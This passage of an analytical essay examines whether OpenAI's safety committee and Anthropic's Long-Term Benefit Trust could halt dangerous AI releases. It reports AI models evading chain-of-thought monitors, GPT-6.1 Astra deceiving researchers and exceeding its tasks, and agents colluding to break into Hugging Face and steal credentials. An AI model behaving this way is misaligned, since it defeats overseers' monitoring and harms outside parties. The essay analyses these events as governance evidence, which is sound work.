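The crisis is better evidence about power. On the first two of the five questions, the 2023 board looked strong because its outside directors had no shares to lose and no investor could vote them out. They lost because everything they controlled depended on employees who could leave, and Microsoft had made sure those employees would lose almost nothing by leaving. The employees wanted their share sale, Thrive wanted the company it had agreed to buy into, and Microsoft wanted its investment to keep its value. All of them might have sided with the board in a dispute about safety, but they had the same financial reason to want Altman back. A board that tried to halt a very valuable model would need the cooperation of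 largely the same groups.

### From an advisory group to an oversight committee

OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024, two weeks after the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led its research on controlling very capable AI. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. The first committee was not independent, because six of its nine members worked for the company whose decisions they were to examine. These were Altman, who was one of the committee's four directors, and five senior employees (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and had 90 days to produce the first set.

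One of those recommendations was to make the committee independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, named Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the new chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and the senior employees were no longer members. The committee gained the authority, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

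| Date | Members | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees | Recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Kolter and three other directors | Authority to delay a release, shared with the full board |
| October 2025 | Kolter and three other directors | Authority to halt a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would permit, under agreements with two states |

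What OpenAI's board had created it could also have abolished. That changed in 2025, when the company needed the consent of two public officials.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI wanted a more ordinary corporate form to raise money more easily, and it first proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. After more than a year of review, the two attorneys general let OpenAI convert its business into a public benefit corporation, on conditions that kept the nonprofit in control.

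The condition most relevant to commercial pressure is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which OpenAI agreed that on safety and security issues its directors must consider only the company's mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule binds SSC members. This duty is unusually strict, because directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance profit against other aims.

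If delaying a model would cost OpenAI $5 billion in sales, a director must ignore the loss to investors when deciding whether to release it. The director may still consider the patients the model might help, or the danger that a less careful company will take the lead, because both concern humanity's benefit from AGI. These permitted reasons often favor release too. The rule is also hard to enforce, because an outsider who sees a director's vote cannot see the motive for it.

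The agreements let the SSC require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. They also require a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or explained how broadly it interprets those words.

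Kolter, as the committee's chair, sits on the foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least one more foundation director hold no seat on the company's board. Only the foundation appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, but both documents use the word "sole" only for the power to appoint, so shareholders may have some power of removal as well.

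Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. But they also gave legal rights to an outside party, California's attorney general. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a new mission for the company or weaker voting rights for itself. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could drop its pledge to pause without anyone's permission.

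### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

The procedure starts with tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities that could cause harm on the scale Anthropic defines as catastrophic: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing it. The Critical threshold is for new kinds of danger and requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

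The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject its advice. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive, Altman, or someone he designates makes the final judgement on whether a model is safe enough. The SSC then oversees that judgement. Management briefs the committee on the tests for major releases, and the committee can accept the decision, ask for more evidence or require a delay.

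If a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, testers would probably rate it High, the Safety Advisory Group would recommend filters, and Altman would decide whether the filters were good enough. The SSC could hold up the launch if he approved weak filters, or if the testers had put the model just below the threshold.

The model that learns to hide its mistakes during training is a harder case. OpenAI treats the undermining of safeguards as a research subject, and the framework does not require a halt when testers find it. The agreements with the states mention halting releases but not halting training. The SSC's approval right may cover training, since the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but that depends on the unpublished contract. The agreements also do not mention withdrawing a model already on sale, such as one that leaves security holes in customers'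 code, though the committee could presumably order that as a safeguard.

A major release reaches the SSC late in the process, when the committee has the most evidence but stopping is also most expensive. By then, OpenAI has paid for the training, and its salespeople and customers may be expecting the model.

### What the committee has done

The SSC reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. When O'Brien asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential.

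Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information had themselves delayed a model, and that the committee had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, quotes the testimony.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the SSC has real influence. The two formal delays partly answer an early criticism from Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But Kolter did not say which models were delayed, how long the delays lasted or what they cost OpenAI. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee,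 or that the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily accept. He was also testifying at a trial where OpenAI had an interest in showing that its nonprofit was in control. There is no public evidence that the SSC has ever permanently stopped a release.

OpenAI could have used the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to show the committee at work. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, because it could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's safeguards were sufficient for release. One strong result was that Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems in a set of simulated tests, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried in 56% of them. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed that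 Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misconduct. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The model behaved better but was harder to monitor, and reasonable people could have approved that tradeoff. Because the SSC had a right of approval, it should have been part of the decision, and the release implies that it cleared the model or at least did not object. Neither of OpenAI's statements mentions the committee, so the public cannot tell whether it asked for changes or whether its members worried about the loss of visibility.

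On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had set. Commercial pressure would be expected to discourage such a correction decision, although GPT-6 Astra was still on sale and OpenAI lost an upgrade, not its main product. It is unclear who made the decision. If the SSC insisted on it against management's wishes, it would be the strongest evidence yet that the committee works as a governance device. If Altman decided alone, it would show that an executive under commercial pressure can sometimes stop without being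 forced to.

### The Hugging Face incident

The power to halt a release did not help in OpenAI's most serious known safety failure, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because no release was involved. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports.

From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to keep apart were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public. OpenAI had not been running the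 monitors that read the models' reasoning on those tests.

Staff therefore had several chances to stop over two months, and each was a small technical decision far below the level of a board committee. Nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC heard about any of them before the attack. OpenAI has since said the committee would oversee its investigation. Part-time directors can examine a failure afterwards, but they could have prevented this one only if someone had reported the early signs to them or they had already set rules about when tests must stop.

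OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 version did not specify any. When testers suspected in August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI stopped some of its training and announced that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing for the new monitoring at about 20%. The company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

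Critics object that OpenAI had not updated the framework by then and was improvising safeguards. The company could reply that the rule requires it to specify safeguards and that it did so, in some detail, in its August and September announcements. Both descriptions are fair. The rule slowed OpenAI down, which is more than many such rules have done. But the company wrote the standard, judged that it had met it, and resumed training within a few weeks, while it had a very valuable model waiting.

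### Shared directors and the foundation's stake

In early September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The foundation's directors were therefore mostly supervising themselves when they oversaw that board.

The overlap matters more because several directors have a stake in OpenAI's growth. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer-service software on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres, and Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. A customer's interests are mixed, since a dangerous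 model would also harm a bank that relies on it, but a late release would harm the bank sooner and more visibly.

The SSC is less exposed to commercial pressure than the full board, because Nakasone and Seligman are not among the six. But three of its four members also sit on the company's board, and D'Angelo's business depends on access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules. If a simple majority decides, the three who sit on both boards can outvote Kolter.

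The foundation also owned 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed in October 2025. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If investors received new shares for all of that money, the foundation's stake fell to about 22% and its value rose to roughly $190 billion. The foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

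At that valuation, a halt that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the foundation about $19 billion on paper. In March 2026 the foundation announced plans to give away at least $1 billion over the following year, and the loss would equal nineteen years of grants at that rate. Under the mission-only rule, the SSC may not protect the stake as an investment. But the money is meant for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, so a director could sincerely believe that losing it would harm humanity. Anthropic's founders face a similar conflict because they have promised most of their shares to charity.

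Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the agreements gave better protection than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have made grants. She said of the directors who serve on both boards that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### The critics' audit and OpenAI's response

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, assessed the twenty commitments the company had made to the attorneys general. It judged that OpenAI had kept five, including the one on the SSC's power to halt releases. It presumed that OpenAI had kept another eight, which nobody could check because the company had published too little. It rated three as potentially broken, one as partly kept and one as uncertain. The remaining two were not yet due. The coalition wanted to find fault, which makes the thirteen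 favourable ratings more credible, although eight of them are only presumptions.

The audit is weakest on the mission-only rule, which it rates as potentially broken because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A serious mistake does not show that directors were thinking about profit, since engineers may have misjudged the risk on their own.

The criticism that the SSC lacks resources is better founded. The agreements require the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff and technical access it reasonably needs, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement. There was no public sign that the foundation had used this right to hire anyone to oversee the company. The foundation had no chief executive, and its first full-time employees, hired in March 2026, worked on grants and general operations. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the company as the part of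 OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a grant-making organisation. Four part-time directors without staff of their own depend heavily on what management tells them, at a company where thousands of agents may be running experiments at once.

The auditors also pointed out that OpenAI published a second, weaker safety document in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. This document leaves out the duty to stop developing a Critical model. OpenAI can face penalties in California for violating the weaker document, while the stronger one is still largely company policy.

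Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when journalists asked that year how it would protect the foundation's independence. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the audit point by point either, but it acted on one of the audit's main complaints that same month, when Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board. Christiano once led OpenAI's research on aligning models with human intentions, later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and then oversaw safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

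His appointment gave the foundation the second separate director that the agreements required, about a month before the deadline. It also gave the board a second specialist who can question test results without relying on management to interpret them. Directors who sit on both boards still heavily outnumber him and Kolter.

### The five questions applied to the committee

Members of the SSC lose much less by stopping a model than OpenAI's executives do. Kolter, for example, has a university career to return to. But the California agreement does not expressly forbid committee members from owning OpenAI shares, and it lets OpenAI's board decide which of its own directors count as independent.

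Investors cannot vote members off the foundation's board, and Altman cannot overrule the Safety and Security Committee on his own. The committee answers to the foundation's other directors, most of whom also run the company. If the directors strip the committee of its powers, attorneys general can go to court, a protection the 2023 board lacked. No agreement protects the committee against a mass staff resignation, and employees will have more at stake if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which its finance chief expects by 2027. The auditors have asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale.

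Management controls most of the information. Kolter is entitled to whatever the company's directors receive, but that does not help if executives do not tell the directors either, which Toner complained had happened in 2023. The foundation's right to staff and technical access could largely solve this if its board chose to use it.

The agreements allow the SSC to halt a release, but nothing obliges it to do so, whatever the test results. The framework's rule about Critical models does require the company to stop, but the company applies that rule itself and can amend it.

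Pressure from rivals can still influence decisions, because directors may treat a careless competitor's lead as a danger to the mission and the framework keeps its exception for rivals' risky releases. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra in August 2026, only days after Anthropic had insisted that it had no need to slow down, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If the SSC had held Astra back for a year, it would have had to justify the delay to colleagues who could see Anthropic taking their customers.

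## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has places for five trustees, who own no part of Anthropic and choose four of its seven directors. They are further from the business than the members of OpenAI's safety committee, most of whom also sit on that company's board. The trustees cannot order anyone to halt a model. They influence such decisions mainly through their power to choose and replace those four directors, who help supervise the executives.

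### The trustees and their share

The trust holds one share of Class T stock. In its registration statement, Anthropic told investors that this stock pays nothing and carries no vote on general shareholder business. Its value is that the trust can generally elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Anthropic wants the trustees to be financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

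Shareholders have no vote on who becomes a trustee. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and fill vacancies by majority vote among themselves, according to Zinner. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. She therefore learns the name of a proposed trustee in advance and can object, though the notice gives her no veto.

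In late October 2026 the trust had four members. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, had just joined.

The fifth seat had been empty since August. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left it to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic (2026) had announced his appointment to the trust, which it called an independent body, only that January. There is no public sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who owns no shares can evidently still gain a great deal from the company, and banning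 trustees from working there for some years after they leave the trust would remove that incentive.

### Who elects each director

Anthropic changed its voting structure when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1%. That share pays nothing, and issuing new shares cannot dilute its vote. The founders' own Class A shares amount to roughly a tenth of Anthropic, so their control far exceeds their financial stake. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their Class A shares and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted.

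Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which pays nothing and carries a vote only on certain matters.

The general vote decides three board seats, and the trust fills the other four. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held each seat shortly before the offering.

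| Seats | Who elected them before the offering | Who elects them now | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Holders of common stock | General vote, in which the founders have 50.1% | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Investors with voting preferred stock | General vote, in which the founders have 50.1% | Yasmin Razavi |
| 4 | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

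As a result of the offering, outside investors lost the one seat they had controlled, and public shareholders did not gain one. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

The exception is when no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share. Its votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a board candidate who wants slower development, three oppose the candidate and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes go against the candidate, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the candidate loses. Investors would therefore decide the seat when the founders were divided over the company's direction.

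The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. The board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over quickly. The Class T share has no expiry date.

Four of the seven seats formally give the trust's appointees control of the board, but they held a majority only briefly before the offering. Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, became their fourth director on 14 April 2026. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the board had split three to three that summer over whether to stop training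 a model, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could probably have decided the matter.

Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

### How to change or overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders. They could also agree one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, which Zinner dates to February 2026. A supermajority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. The article calls this last route "a kind of failsafe", meant to protect shareholders if the trustees went too far.

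The required supermajority was to increase as the technology became more powerful. It has been reported as 75% and later as 85%. Critics worried that a few large investors, most obviously Amazon and Google, might together reach such a threshold.

The new share classes make that much less likely. If the threshold were 85% of the general vote, the founders would need the votes of about 70% of Class A shares (34.9 of the class's 49.9 percentage points). At 75%, they would need about half. Investors could not reach either threshold without the founders. These figures assume that Class F votes count toward the threshold like any others, which may not be the case under the trust's rules.

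Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the Class E stock could give employees a formal vote on the trust's future without giving them one on ordinary business. In 2023, shareholders in general, including outside investors, held the failsafe. Now the founders and employees would hold it, and most of them know far more about AI risk than a pension fund's managers do.

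They also have more of their own money at stake. If a halt cut the share price to 10% below the offer price, the seven founders would together lose about $14 billion on paper, and employees would lose about $25 billion. If Anthropic's employees had a vote and the founders agreed with them, they would not need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

A more exact account is difficult because some of the governing documents were secret for so long. The company's charter is public, and the offering documents explain the share classes. But loops found in early October that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, to which the trust appears to be a party, was public. The voting agreement might restrict whom the trust can appoint. The charter at the time gave shareholders no way to override the trust, and it allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with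 the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several share classes, so loops presumed that any power to dissolve the trust was in the unpublished trust agreement.

Secrecy matters here because trustees will behave differently depending on how easily others can remove their powers. A trustee may be less willing to press an unpopular point knowing that a staff vote could dissolve the trust than knowing that the founders would need the support of 70% of outside shareholders. Outsiders who cannot see the rule cannot tell which situation Anthropic's trustees are in.

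### From choosing directors to stopping a model

Although the trust controls the board, the trustees do not decide what Anthropic releases. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the registration statement says explicitly that they have no authority over daily management or setting strategy. They do have smaller rights, some from the charter and some from Anthropic's safety policy.

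| Matter | The trustees' part |
|---|---|
| Transfer of a sufficiently capable model, or of a majority of the shares | Advance notice, under the October 2026 charter |
| Major decisions about AI's risks and its effects on society | Advice to the company's leaders |
| Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Consultation |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Power to request a review and approve the reviewers |
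| Risk Report that relies largely on rivals posing the same danger | Approval, together with the board |
| Conversion of the trust's own Class T stock | Consent, under the October 2026 charter |
| Four seats on the board | Election and removal of directors |
| Halting training, delaying a release or withdrawing a model | No known direct power |

The *Wall Street Journal* wrote that the trust could block important company decisions under undisclosed terms, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The article appeared four days before the registration statement became public. Both accounts can be right, because trustees with a right to approve a particular transaction or report can block it without having any general say over models.

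Suppose testers find that a new model gives novices usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and the chief executive wants to launch it with filters that the trustees consider weak. The trustees can advise him to wait. If he refuses, they can take their concerns to the four directors they elected. Those directors may agree, and a majority of the board can order a delay.

But the directors do not take orders from the trust. They owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and they have to use their own judgement. If they side with the chief executive, the trustees can only remove some of them and elect others who might vote for a delay. The trustees would have to find suitable people, persuade them to join a board in the middle of a dispute, and give them time to read the evidence. This could easily take weeks, and the company might launch the model within days. The new directors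 could still withdraw it, but its users would already have received the instructions.

The threat of removal by the trust can influence decisions faster than an actual removal. A director who expects to lose the seat for approving a reckless launch may oppose it, and a chief executive who foresees that vote may not propose the launch at all. This requires directors to believe that the trustees would remove them, and there is no public record of the trustees removing anyone.

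Members of OpenAI's committee can require a delay themselves, without persuading or replacing anyone, if they hear about the problem. Anthropic's trustees have more power over who runs the company but less over any particular model, so they are better placed to address a slow decline in the company's standards than a disagreement about next week's launch.

### What Delaware law asks of the directors

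Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations (PBCs), directors decide how much weight to give each of the interests they must balance. They fulfil their duty to balance those interests if their decision is informed and disinterested and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

If Anthropic's board halted a model and lost $5 billion in sales, a shareholder who sued would have to show that the directors had not informed themselves, had a conflict of interest, or had made a decision that no sensible person would make. A board with serious test results could easily answer that. Directors of an ordinary company can also justify an expensive safety measure, but they usually have to connect it to the shareholders' long-term benefit, while Anthropic's directors can say openly that they put the public first.

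The same standard protects them if they release the model. They could point to the medical research it would speed up, the customers who depend on it and the revenue it would bring, and a court would be very unlikely to replace their judgement with its own. OpenAI's mission-only rule is stricter on this point.

Under Delaware law, owning shares also does not by itself give a PBC's director a conflict of interest in this balancing. A co-founder with about $20 billion in stock can therefore vote on whether to halt the product that gives the stock its value. The rule is understandable, because start-ups often pay directors in shares, and few of those directors could otherwise vote on anything. But it leaves in place the form of commercial pressure that matters most at Anthropic, which is directors' own shareholdings. The trust's rule against financial interests does not remove this pressure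 either, because it covers the trustees and not the executives on the board.

Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, even if a model harms them, but the offering made it easier for shareholders to sue. At a private company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 would have cost about $19 billion. At a listed company $2 million of stock is enough. On 20 November that was about 22,500 shares, and many employees probably own more. An engineer who thought the board had ignored a danger could now bring a case, though winning it would still be very hard.

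### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's best-documented act of costly restraint came in spring 2026, before this share structure existed. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, including major operating systems and web browsers. The company withheld the model from general sale and gave access to a limited group of technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It offered the group up to $100 million in free use.

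This was a correction decision in the narrow sense that it limited a release, and it cost Anthropic money. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion, judging by its third-quarter revenue and growth rate. If a general release would have raised sales by a tenth, holding the model back cost more than $1 billion in that quarter alone. The true figure could be much lower, because many customers who could not buy Mythos presumably bought an older Claude model, and a very large model uses computing capacity that Anthropic could sell in other forms.

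Some observers also saw a commercial benefit in the decision. A model too dangerous to sell attracts enormous attention, and giving it first to large technology companies strengthens relations with some of the world's most valuable customers. The danger could still be real, but these benefits make the episode a weaker test of whether Anthropic would accept a loss that brought it nothing in return.

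The kind of danger Mythos posed also made restraint easier. Attackers could have used it to break into the systems of Anthropic's own customers and suppliers, who therefore had much more reason to want a delay than they would have if the danger were instructions for making a biological virus.

The trustees reportedly had a part in the decision. They probably only advised, since they had no direct power over releases. The directors they had chosen became a majority only when Narasimhan joined the board, a week after Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders can choose to limit a valuable model, and perhaps that they listen to the trustees. It shows little about what the trust could do if those leaders had decided to go ahead.

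### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think that a body like the trust could do harm if it ever used its full power. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk" because people appointed to guard a company's mission may hurt its investors and also defeat the mission. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, describes their argument and the case behind it.

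When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The members chose their own successors and could override Unilever on matters within that mission. In 2021 they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension holdings in Unilever worth nearly $1 billion. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months.

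In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's independent directors and gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had wanted to end those sales, but their effort led to an arrangement they could not undo. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company.

The financial part of this story needs some caution, because Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 when investors disliked its attempt to buy a healthcare business from GSK, a bid unrelated to ice cream. But the damage to the mission is clear enough without the share price.

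Fried applies the same reasoning to the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, after which most of the directors behind it and some safety researchers left OpenAI. Fried concludes that the attempt to increase safety probably reduced it. He thinks Anthropic is better designed because its investors could end the trust, a power he calls a kill switch. He expects the trustees to drop plans that investors strongly dislike, and sees this as a sensible limit on people who might otherwise do anything they wanted.

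For correction decisions, that limit is also the weakness. Investors will object most to the plans that cost them most, and halting a leading model could cost them hundreds of billions of dollars. If trustees back down whenever investors object strongly, commercial pressure will decide the cases the trust is supposed to protect from it. Fried made his argument in June 2026, before the public offering gave founders a majority of the general vote. Outside investors have since lost much of their control over the switch, but if Mowshowitz is right, that control now belongs to founders and employees with large shareholdings.

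Fried's worry is still serious. Trustees can be wrong about a danger, and a small, self-selecting group should not be able to ruin a company unchecked. But two failures are too few to show how mission guardians usually behave, and both involved dramatic acts against a parent company or a chief executive. A guardian who could only delay a particular model for a fixed number of weeks would do much less damage by being wrong, and owners would have less reason to abolish the role afterwards. Anthropic's trustees cannot directly impose a short delay, but they can replace most of the board, which in a crisis might set off the kind of revolt OpenAI's directors faced.

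### Whether the trust has any real power

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that the trust is too weak to matter. They point out that shareholders can change its powers, that the rules for doing so were secret, and that the company and some groups of long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement. People who might benefit from an unsafe launch can therefore challenge the trustees in court, while the public cannot. The trustees have also been slow to use the power they have, leaving one of their four board seats empty for at least four months in 2026.

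The trust has had some effect on Anthropic's governance. It chose the company's lead independent director, Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official. It also kept its seats through the largest public offering on record, when new investors might have insisted on getting rid of it. Anthropic also seems to have reduced investors' influence over the board as the trust's grew. An earlier charter required certain matters in a confidential agreement to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by investors. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the trust's four directors could not have approved such a matter alone. loops found that this provision had been removed from the charter by October 2026.

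Whether the trust would use its power for safety is a separate question. Mowshowitz thinks that it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support his view. The four have run a health charity, a think tank, a central bank and large scientific projects, but none made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who did, was among the first trustees but left in 2024. A former central banker may be very good at resisting pressure from people with money at stake. But the trust also needs to recognize when the evidence behind a safety claim is weak, and the trustees may have to rely on Anthropic's own staff for that.

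Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the trust shields decisions without monitoring them. At an ordinary listed company, shareholders can eventually replace managers who perform badly. At Anthropic, the trust and the founders choose the whole board between them, so outside shareholders have very little power. This protects a chief executive who wants to delay a model at great expense, but it equally protects one who wants to release a model too early, unless the trustees monitor the company closely.

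This criticism seems stronger than the claim that the trust is powerless, because it does not depend on secret voting rules. Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation, and Stubbs is a working professor. They can read reports and ask good questions, but they can't follow thousands of experiments. The trust's right to request an outside review partly addresses this problem, as does the access that Anthropic has begun to give evaluators inside the company. Gadinis's objection would be much weaker if trustees regularly used such reviews and published what they had asked for.

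### The five questions applied to the trust

The trustees own no shares, so they lose no money directly if there is a halt. On this point the trust does better than any other part of Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's committee, whose members are not expressly barred from owning stock. The main reason for doubt is Cuéllar's move to the company. However, executives, rather than the trustees, make correction decisions, and they are supervised by a board that includes at least two founders with very large shareholdings.

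Neither investors nor the chief executive can vote a trustee out, and a trustee who wants another term needs only the support of the other trustees. The more serious risk is that the trust's own powers could be changed. If founders and employees can make that change together, the two groups whose wealth is most concentrated in Anthropic can overrule trustees who have no financial stake in it. They might be reluctant, since many joined because of the company's mission and the public would notice. But OpenAI's staff also believed in a mission, and nearly all of them signed the 2023 letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned.

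Anthropic controls most of what the trustees know. They receive advance notice of certain transfers of models and shares, and they must see a Risk Report before they can approve it. But if a model began to hide its mistakes halfway through training, the trustees might not find out unless an executive or a director told them. They can ask outside reviewers to check the company's reports, but that helps only after the company has written one.

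The trustees are not required to act on any test result. They may advise, request a review, remove a director or wait. The board has no firmer duty, because Delaware law lets it weigh the danger against other interests and reach almost any honest conclusion.

A trustee who owns no shares can still be swayed by pressure from rivals. A trustee who accepts Anthropic's argument against pausing while rivals continue could support releasing a risky model because OpenAI or Google was about to release a similar one.

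## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

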